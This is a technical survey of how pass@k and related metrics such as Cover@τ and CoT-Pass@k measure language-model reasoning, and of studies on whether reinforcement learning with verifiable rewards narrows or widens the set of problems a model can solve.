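With ten rollouts, two of them correct, and k = 3, the estimator gives 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased because any three of the ten rollouts are a fair sample of three attempts.

The estimate is least precise when k equals n. It is then 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, which was 1,024 for the 2024 AIME. That competition has 30 problems, so a single lucky rollout can raise the score at k = 1,024 by 3.3 points.

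Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, listed the problems that a model failed in all of 640 attempts. They observed that after many attempts, further ones rarely solve anything new. But a problem with a 0.1% success rate would still have a 53% chance of being on their list, so calling a problem "unsolvable" means little without stating the number of attempts.

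### Solved problems and strategies

The pass@k estimator uses only the number of correct rollouts. Suppose one model always tries the bijection on the cube-tower problem and gets it right half the time. Another model chooses evenly among the bijection, casework and inclusion–exclusion, and gets each right half the time. Both have the same pass@k for every k, although the second model uses three times as many strategies.

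Variety can still affect the score when different problems need different strategies. Suppose half the problems in a test can be solved only by casework and the other half only by a bijection. A model that always uses casework and makes no mistakes solves the same half of the problems every time. A model that picks between the two strategies at random solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.6%.

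A steeply rising pass@k curve shows that a model's successes are spread over many problems, but not whether its attempts differed in strategy or only in accidental mistakes. A model that used one strategy suited to every problem would also produce such a curve if it made an arithmetic mistake in half its rollouts.

### What a guess can achieve

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random, without reading the questions, has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%, which is about 19 of the 30 problems.

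Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when there are fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. Guessing at random among those 30 would solve 89% of the problems with 64 attempts and nearly 100% with 256. Their untrained model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. Programming problems are much harder to guess because the code has to pass a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues regard pass@k as reliable for them.

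Language models guess better than chance. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had a 4-billion-parameter model give only final answers, without reasoning. They collected its 64 most likely answers by beam search, which extends the most probable partial texts. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

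The model seems to do this partly by estimating roughly how large the answer should be. For a problem whose answer is 809, its candidates included 807, 808 and 810, and also 506, 675 and 1012. Some answers may also have appeared in its training data. Mang and colleagues consider this a likely contributor, though their evidence is only a correlation.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for guesses in written solutions. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They cut each solution into 20 pieces. After each piece, they had the model finish the solution 128 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. This success rate usually jumped when the text reached a useful idea. But in some correct solutions it stayed near zero until the end, so nothing the model had written before then made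 the right answer likely.

They counted a correct solution as a guess if the success rate was below 5% at the second-to-last point. On the 2024 AIME, leaving out problems that a model always solved, the shares were:

| Model | Correct solutions counted as guesses |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% |

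In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long, inconclusive argument, then gave the correct answer, "80", but wrote that its reasoning didn't support the number. On MATH-500, an easier collection, the shares were below 2% for all six models. On a multiple-choice science test with four options, they were 18% and 19% for the two models tested, with the cut-off raised to 25% to allow for chance.

A late jump isn't always a guess. Bachmann and colleagues found a solution in which the last jump came from a simple calculation that the model usually got wrong. A rule based only on timing could count such a solution as a guess, and it would also miss a model that guesses early and then writes a justification.

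A guessing share of 14% can still distort pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct rather than averaging over rollouts. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer in 1 rollout out of 10,000 and guesses it in 1 out of 200. With 1,024 attempts, its pass@k on that problem is over 99%, while sound reasoning alone would give it about 10%. Guesses affect pass@k most on the hardest problems, which are also the ones that determine where a reasoning boundary lies.

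### Reading the reasoning

Yue and colleagues were aware of this and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. In GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, their base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had correct reasoning.

For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that looked guessable. They asked the model many times for answers without reasoning, and dropped any problem it sometimes got right but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. This left 18 of the 30 problems. The base model had solved seven of those with a success rate below 5%. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one correct chain of reasoning. Deng and colleagues also read a random sample of outputs and found that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, but they give no figures.

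These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most of a large pass@k, but they are small. Five out of six is compatible with a true share from about 36% to nearly 100%.

"Correct reasoning" also needs a definition. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by the base model as examples of correct chains. One solves a problem about 900 residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts. After several failed attempts, it sets up the right equation, but then gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the sum of the four groups and 805 instead of 905 for the amount to subtract. The two errors cancel, so the solution reaches the correct answer, 73. Someone counting strategies would want to keep this solution because its main idea works, but a requirement that reasoning be free of errors would exclude it.

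Mang and colleagues applied a stricter standard and got a much less reassuring result. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning behind every correct answer that their RLVR-trained, 4-billion-parameter model gave on the 2024 AIME. Gemini's judgments had agreed well with those of experts, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the right answer on about 58% of problems but produced a solution that passed the check on only 26.7%.

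That gap of 31 points isn't all guessing. When four people classified flawed solutions with correct answers, they recorded 131 flaws of six kinds:

- 34 steps that skipped a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero;
- 22 invalid methods that happened to give the right number;
- 21 rules inferred from a few cases;
- 21 "miracle steps", where the right result appeared without a derivation;
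- 18 unproved assumptions;
- 15 errors that didn't affect the answer.

A miracle step is close to a guess, but a solution that skips a condition can still use a good strategy. Much of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues could come from this difference in strictness. The two groups also studied different models, and Mang and colleagues didn't remove guessable problems first.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

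The simplest protection against guessing is a smaller k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stops at 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. At k = 32, a random AIME guesser scores only 3%. But a model that soundly solves a problem 1% of the time scores only 28% on it, so a small k can also miss rare successes.

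Dragoi and colleagues propose to state the required reliability directly. Cover@τ is the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the rollouts are correct. Their example uses the same success rates as the two models that relied on casework and bijections:

| | 50% success on every problem | 100% on half the problems, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
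| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

By pass@k, the model with even success rates is never worse. Cover@τ shows that it solves more problems but none of them reliably.

The two measures are closely related. For one problem with success rate p, the quantity 1 − (1 − p)^k is the area under the curve k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between 0 and p. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

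Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% have 92% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained models on two kinds of algebra problem and tested them on integrals. At a threshold of 0.2, standard GRPO covered 66.0% of the problems, compared with 62.0% for KL-Cov, a variant meant to preserve exploration. At 0.8, KL-Cov covered more, 56.3% compared with 48.7% for standard GRPO.

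A threshold removes guesses only if it is higher than their success rate. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guesses are right 25% of the time, so they pass a threshold of 0.2. A model that has memorised an answer could pass any threshold. Cover@τ also gives no credit for a sound strategy that works in 2% of rollouts, and it distinguishes between strategies no better than pass@k does.

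### Asking a judge to approve the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives models credit for inaccurate or incomplete reasoning, a point they use to defend reinforcement learning. To measure soundness, they propose CoT-Pass@k, which counts a rollout as a success only if the answer is correct and an LLM judge approves the reasoning. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but c is the number of rollouts that meet both conditions. If four of ten rollouts have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of those four, pass@3 is 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

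Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge and tested up to k = 1,024 attempts. The judge reads each solution three times, looking for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. Depending on the rule, a solution needs one approval, a majority or all three to pass. Wen and colleagues report that manual checks confirmed the judge's reliability.

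In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step with a perturbation set. They started from 720 correct solutions by two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The problems came from the 2026 AIME in English, Turkish and Portuguese, a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. A program made four altered copies of each solution:

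1. It changed one number in the middle and left the final answer correct.
2. It deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end.
3. It changed only the final answer.
4. It replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it occurred.

Including the originals, that made 3,600 texts. Wen and colleagues' original judge and two larger models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, each assessed every text three times. The table shows how often a text received more approvals than rejections.

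| Text | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Answer changed throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. Changing the final answer had a large effect on the two bigger judges' verdicts, but both accepted more of these solutions when the wrong number also appeared in the reasoning. A judge that checked the mathematics should have rejected that version at least as often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the reasoning and the answer largely determines these two judges' verdicts. The original judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the wrong number also appeared in the reasoning.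 It was also unstable, splitting its three votes on 22% of the unaltered solutions that received three verdicts.

The result for the changed number is weaker than it looks because most of these solutions run to thousands of tokens, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. A lenient reader could reasonably treat some of the changes as slips in a sound argument. Deleting the last quarter may also leave the main argument intact if the model had already found the answer and was checking it. Comparing the two kinds of wrong answer avoids this problem, but it gives only indirect evidence about the metric, because CoT-Pass@k never uses the judge on wrong answers.

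### A gap that shrank

Taşaltı and colleagues then measured how much the judge changes the score. With Qwen3.6 as judge and 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points below pass@k for four older models from the Qwen2.5 family (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 23.0) and 4.1 points below for six newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families (2.7 to 5.5). With Gemma 4 as judge, the average gaps were almost the same, at 19.9 and 4.4 points.

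Part of the change comes from the judge's approval rate, which was 61.6% for the older models' correct answers and 94.8% for the newer models'. The number of correct rollouts also matters, because a problem still counts as solved if the judge approves just one. The older models typically had at most eight correct rollouts on a problem they solved, and the judge rejected all of them in 80 of 116 such cases. The newer models typically had at least 33, and the judge rejected all of them in 1 of 287 cases.

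A small gap could mean that the newer models reason soundly, or that they write flawed reasoning that agrees with the answer and gets past the judges. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and the test with altered solutions gives reason to doubt the judges. But the judges rejected more than a third of the older models' correct answers, so they respond to something in naturally flawed solutions that the slightly altered ones lacked. Experts could check whether the judges were right by reading a sample of the rejected and approved solutions.

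Token limits had a much larger effect than the judge. The two Qwen3.5 models hit the 16,384-token limit in 84% to 90% of their attempts at the English AIME, and unfinished attempts count as wrong. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, and CoT-Pass@64 rose by the same amount.

Judges can also run out of tokens. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 models' solutions to the competition problems, it reached its token limit in 33% to 54% of judgements, usually without giving a verdict. For solutions written in thinking mode, where the models write long reasoning before answering, the gap was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgements as approvals would remove up to 93% of the gap found with Gemma 4 as judge.

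### What a pass@k score needs beside it

A pass@k score is hard to interpret without the settings behind it, and these vary between studies:

| Study | Largest k | Temperature | Token limit | Check of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.6 | 16,384 | People read solutions to the hardest problems |
| Deng and colleagues | 640 | 0.6 | 8,192 | People read a random sample |
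| Mang and colleagues | 1,024 | 1.0 | 16,000 | An LLM judge, tested against experts |
| Taşaltı and colleagues | 64 | 0.6 | 16,384 to 65,536 | LLM judges, tested with altered solutions |

Researchers should report n as well as k, along with the number of problems, so that readers can see how much one lucky rollout could change the result. They should also report temperature because it affects models differently. Yue and colleagues' base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. Most of these studies also sampled each token from only the most likely options that together have 95% of the probability. If a rare strategy begins with a token outside that group, the model can't start it that way, no matter how many attempts it gets.

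Evaluations should report the token limit along with the share of rollouts that reached it. If that share is large, a low score may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

Random guessing among N equally likely answers gives a baseline pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k. The tested model's own pass@k when it has to answer without reasoning is a harder baseline to beat, since Mang and colleagues found that such answers can be much better than random.

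Checking the reasoning takes the most work. In Taşaltı and colleagues' main comparison, each judge wrote almost as many tokens as the models that solved the problems. Human readers can save effort by starting with problems that have only a few correct rollouts, because a single guess can decide the score on those problems.

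## Does reinforcement learning narrow or widen what a model can solve?

Researchers broadly agree that RLVR raises pass@1. They disagree about what it does to the reasoning boundary, the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts. The boundary widens if training also lets the model solve new problems, but stays the same or shrinks if training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A model can gain some problems and lose others in the same run, so much of the dispute is about whether the gains outnumber the losses.

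### When the base model overtakes

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for narrowing. They compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six collections of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every collection as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva collection, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where guessing rarely works, and on problems with images.

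Lucky guesses could favour a base model at large k, but a check of the reasoning in solutions to the hardest problems showed no advantage for the trained models. The trained model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 23 of the 25 GSM8K problems it rarely solved and for 4 of 6 such AIME problems, one fewer than the base model in each case.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether changes to training or sampling would remove the effect. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. In both cases, the base model still had a higher pass@k at large k.

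Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a clearly higher pass@k than its base model as the number of attempts grew. So pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their evidence for this is thinner. They found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model assigned a high probability, on average, to each successive token. But they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also stay low when a solution contains a single improbable step. In a 500-token solution, one decisive token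 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 2%.

### Problems gained and problems lost

An average score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared base and trained models problem by problem, counting a problem as gained if only the trained model ever solved it and lost if only the base model did. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each problem in science, programming, logic and factual recall.

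Two of the trained models are versions of ProRL, which NVIDIA researchers had presented in 2025 as evidence that long training widens the boundary. Four of Wu's co-authors had worked on ProRL.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
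| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. For ProRL, sampling luck can't explain the imbalance. Two identical models would also differ on some problems they rarely solve, but with about as many gains as losses.

Some of the losses probably have little to do with reasoning. For version 1 of ProRL, 26 of the 163 lost problems are short factual questions, and a model that varies its answers more has more chances to hit on the right fact. At 8,192 attempts, random guessing alone would solve nearly every AIME problem, so some losses in mathematics may be lost guesses. The programming collections give the cleanest comparison. Version 1 lost 37 problems and gained 16 on them, so losses still outnumber gains, but by a smaller ratio.

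Wu and colleagues also followed a smaller DeepSeek model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allowing 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, the number of gained problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model at some point solved one more problem than at the start, but by the end it solved fewer.

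Wu and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, found that imitation did better than reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other with DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the imitation copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six collections, while the DAPO copy solved fewer than the base model on four and more on two. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2%, the imitation copy 66.9% and the DAPO copy 55.1%, even though the DAPO copy solved more than the imitation copy with a single attempt.

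*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) also seems to support the narrowing side, but one of its most striking results is weaker than it looks. The study took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The base model had failed these problems when always choosing the most probable token, but with sampling its pass@1 was already 23.5% and its pass@4 was 60%, so they were far from the boundary of what it could solve.

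Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement in another small model came from formatting. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they instead added the internal activity patterns that training had strengthened to the untrained model, the share rose to 19.2%. Many of these patterns were tied to step breaks and answer markers. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less at first, but rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over another 2,000 training steps, so a short run may be a poor test of what longer training can do.

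### Long runs, partial credit and a teacher

The idea behind ProRL was to train for longer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from the reference model comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, which resets the penalty to near zero and allows training to continue.

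Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its base model on 15 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators, allowing up to 16,384 attempts. On nine kinds, both models eventually solved everything. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three others, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On the last three, the base model overtook it. In one of these, which asks how many legs a group of animals has, ProRL solved 28% of puzzles with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

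The table of gained and lost problems leaves out Reasoning Gym, which was part of ProRL's training material. So ProRL may have widened the boundary on a few tasks similar to those it was trained on and narrowed it on most others. Formatting could have exaggerated its lead on the puzzles, since the base model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected, such as "k h g a g h k" for "khgaghk". ProRL still led on the three tasks after Wu and colleagues corrected for many such cases.

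In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted a task that no model could have seen before, so they turned *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots, into a small programming language. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its coloured tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

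Training with the usual all-or-nothing reward failed, because no rollout ever passed every test. Training on the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. What worked was to use both in order:

1. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed. By the end of this stage, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct.
2. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%.
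3. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving all of the test problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report gains on ordinary mathematics. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each training problem. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the boundary of what the model could solve, half just inside it and half just outside. The model learned from these solutions before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

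Their models gained more individual problems than they lost, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' result. The base models failed 538 problems, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The trained models failed 350, which implies that they lost only 38. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are inconsistent, because it is listed as failing 86 problems but its pass rates imply 53. The other four models gained 173 problems and lost 33, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that model.

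The low starting scores are a bigger concern. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME in 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 83.3% with the same number of attempts. A tight token limit or a strict answer format could produce this gap. If so, some of the problems counted as newly solved may be ones the base models could already solve, but whose answers were cut off or rejected for their format.

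### Updates that can't widen the boundary

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training does widen the boundary but that standard methods hide the gain. Suppose one of a problem's eight rollouts is correct. The estimated success rate is then 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256,

which falls short of 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Making the model more reliable on this problem can hardly raise pass@256 any further. The update still makes the sampled correct solution more probable at the expense of others, however, and most updates in a standard run go to problems like this. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

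A single success can be luck. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%, but about 4% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Such cases are rare enough that the approximation is usually good. If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, as Yuan and colleagues do in their training method, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is 99.9%.

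In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

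Resampling would solve some "unsolvable" problems even without further training, so an experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides more convincing evidence. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both collections they tested. It tended to fall when they trained only on problems with more successes, with larger declines for problems the model solved more often.

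Under standard GRPO, a model can't learn from a group of eight failed attempts, because equal rewards produce advantages of zero. Yuan and colleagues made this possible by giving each wrong attempt a reward of −1 and not subtracting the group average. Each update then made the failed attempts less probable, which left more probability for other responses.

The full method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, mostly prevents losses. Its pass@256 was 96.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the base model, and 81.1% on Minerva, compared with 80.9%. Both scored 78.5% on OlympiadBench. The only clear gain was on AIME 2025, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

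### Rare successes that training never sees

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studies how a model loses the ability to solve a problem, focusing on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. A single attempt at one of these problems usually fails, but 256 attempts often include a success. If the success rate is 1%, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, chance of containing no correct solution. Under GRPO, such a group provides no signal about the problem. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the same parameters and making the model's output more uniform. A rare correct solution can therefore become even rarer before training has had much chance to reward it.

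Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in three runs. On Omni-MATH, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. In another test on 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points among the rarely solved ones. It is unclear how many problems account for that fall, because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in this group alone in the main results, but 201 for all groups combined in an appendix.

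As a remedy, Zhou first samples the base model eight times on each training problem. If at least one attempt succeeds, training proceeds as usual. If none does, training ignores the reward for that problem and instead penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

Zhou's remedy is nearly the opposite of Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues train mainly on problems with no observed success, while Zhou withholds the reward from those problems and trains on the rest. Both remedies beat standard training at 256 attempts, so the two studies can't both be right about the main source of the damage. In one of Zhou's control runs, which dropped the problems with no observed success, pass@256 was 70.5%, slightly above the base model. Under Yuan and colleagues' account, it should have declined. But that was a single run, and the two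 studies used different training problems and reward schemes. Someone would need to try both remedies on the same model to settle this.

### Could longer training reverse the losses?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides are partly right because they describe different stages of training. Their mathematics covers a model choosing among options for a single token. Each option has a score that determines its probability, and the expected change in that score after an update is proportional to

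π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)],

where π(v) is the probability of option v, A(v) is its advantage, and the sum covers all the other options. When advantages are measured from the average reward, this simplifies to π(v) × A(v). An option that the model rarely chooses therefore gets only a small push, even if it is the best one.

Suppose the options are three strategies for one problem. The push is each strategy's share of rollouts multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average:

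| Strategy | Success rate | Early share | Early push | Later share | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 30% | +0.102 | 98% | 0 |
| Rare but better | 100% | 1% | +0.008 | 1% | +0.005 |
| Faulty | 0% | 69% | −0.110 | 1% | −0.005 |

Early in training, reinforcement learning reinforces the familiar strategy about 12 times as strongly as the better one, and the range of problems the model can solve can shrink. Once the familiar strategy dominates, its success rate is about equal to the average, so it gains nothing more. The better strategy is still reinforced and can start to replace it.

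The later stage occurs only if the rare strategy survives until then, which Zhou doubts, and succeeds more often than the familiar one. If both strategies always succeed, every advantage is zero, so training does not favour the rare one.

The timing in the experiments doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' account very well either. They describe losses first and gains later, but in the runs by Wu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, models started solving new problems early and losses accumulated later. Those runs may have been too short to reach the second stage. ProRL was meant to run much longer, but its second version gained 12 more problems than the first and lost 12 more, so the net loss stayed at 127.

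### Better steps can make new solutions

Another way to reconcile the two sides is that training could make individual steps more reliable. A model can fail at a long solution even if it is capable of every step. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem in about 0.1% of attempts, so 128 attempts will usually contain no success. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. With 20 steps, the success rate rises from about one in a million to 36%.

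Training that only sharpens steps a model can already do can still let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Wu and colleagues suggest this may explain ProRL's lead on graph colouring and similar puzzles, where a solution combines many small operations and one mistake ruins it. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

Sun and colleagues report some direct evidence from another task, writing programs that simulate a bouncing ball. They trained models separately on cases where the container rotates and cases where the object rotates, then tested them on cases where both rotate. The models did well on these combinations, though less well as the problems became harder. They did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the motion repeats forever. This suggests that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills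 into new solutions much more readily than it can supply a missing idea.

### Does "0 of 128" mean impossible?

A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. The table shows the highest rate that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with no success on a problem:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
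| 16,384 | 0.018% |

Failing all 128 attempts at a single problem is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve it. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers a family of similar problems. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, it failed all 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%.

Even that doesn't mean the true success rate was zero. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so a rate of 0.023% would have produced a correct program about once every six steps. Training with the all-or-nothing reward made no progress, which suggests that the true rate was even lower or that the successes were too rare to learn from.

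Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every token some probability, and so every possible solution. The base model could therefore almost always have produced a given solution, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts it would need. By that standard, going from less than 0.023% to nearly 100% is a real widening for anyone who can make only a few hundred attempts.

Solving *Manufactoria* problems doesn't show that the model found a new strategy. The programs resemble finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states as they read their input and are a standard topic in computer science. The model may have already known the idea and learned only how to express it in an unfamiliar language with very few commands. Sun and colleagues, however, argue that the limited commands call for distinctive strategies. Reading a sample of the successful programs, or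 asking the base model to explain a solution in plain English, would help show whether the strategy was new.

### What counts as reinforcement learning alone?

Training with partial credit is still reinforcement learning, because a program computes the share of tests passed and no one shows the model a solution. Partial credit gives the model much more information than a verdict of right or wrong, but it requires a task where half-right attempts are recognisable, such as writing a program that can be run against a test suite. Mathematics problems with a single final answer are usually unsuitable. The model also still has to find its own solutions when researchers choose which problems to train it on and in what order.

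Cai and colleagues used only 20 worked solutions from a teacher per round, but these could contain strategies the model was missing. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had already found that imitation can widen the boundary of what a model can solve, whereas reinforcement learning narrows it. Cai and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning alone narrows the boundary. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without the later reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

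The term "base model" causes a similar problem. ProRL started from a model that had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning. When ProRL fails to go beyond its base model's strategies, those strategies may themselves have come from reinforcement learning in a larger model.

### Small open models and the largest systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on mathematics or short programs. Yuan and colleagues and Zhou each base their main results on a single model with about 7 billion parameters. In Wu and colleagues' table, the two 14-billion-parameter models lost the fewest problems. Larger models may be less prone to narrowing, or these two training recipes may simply have changed the models less.

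Developers of the largest systems can run more rollouts per problem, which makes rare successes easier to find. They can also train for much longer, which could bring either Yao and colleagues' second stage or more overtraining. Yue and colleagues suggest that continued scaling, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might overcome the limit they found.

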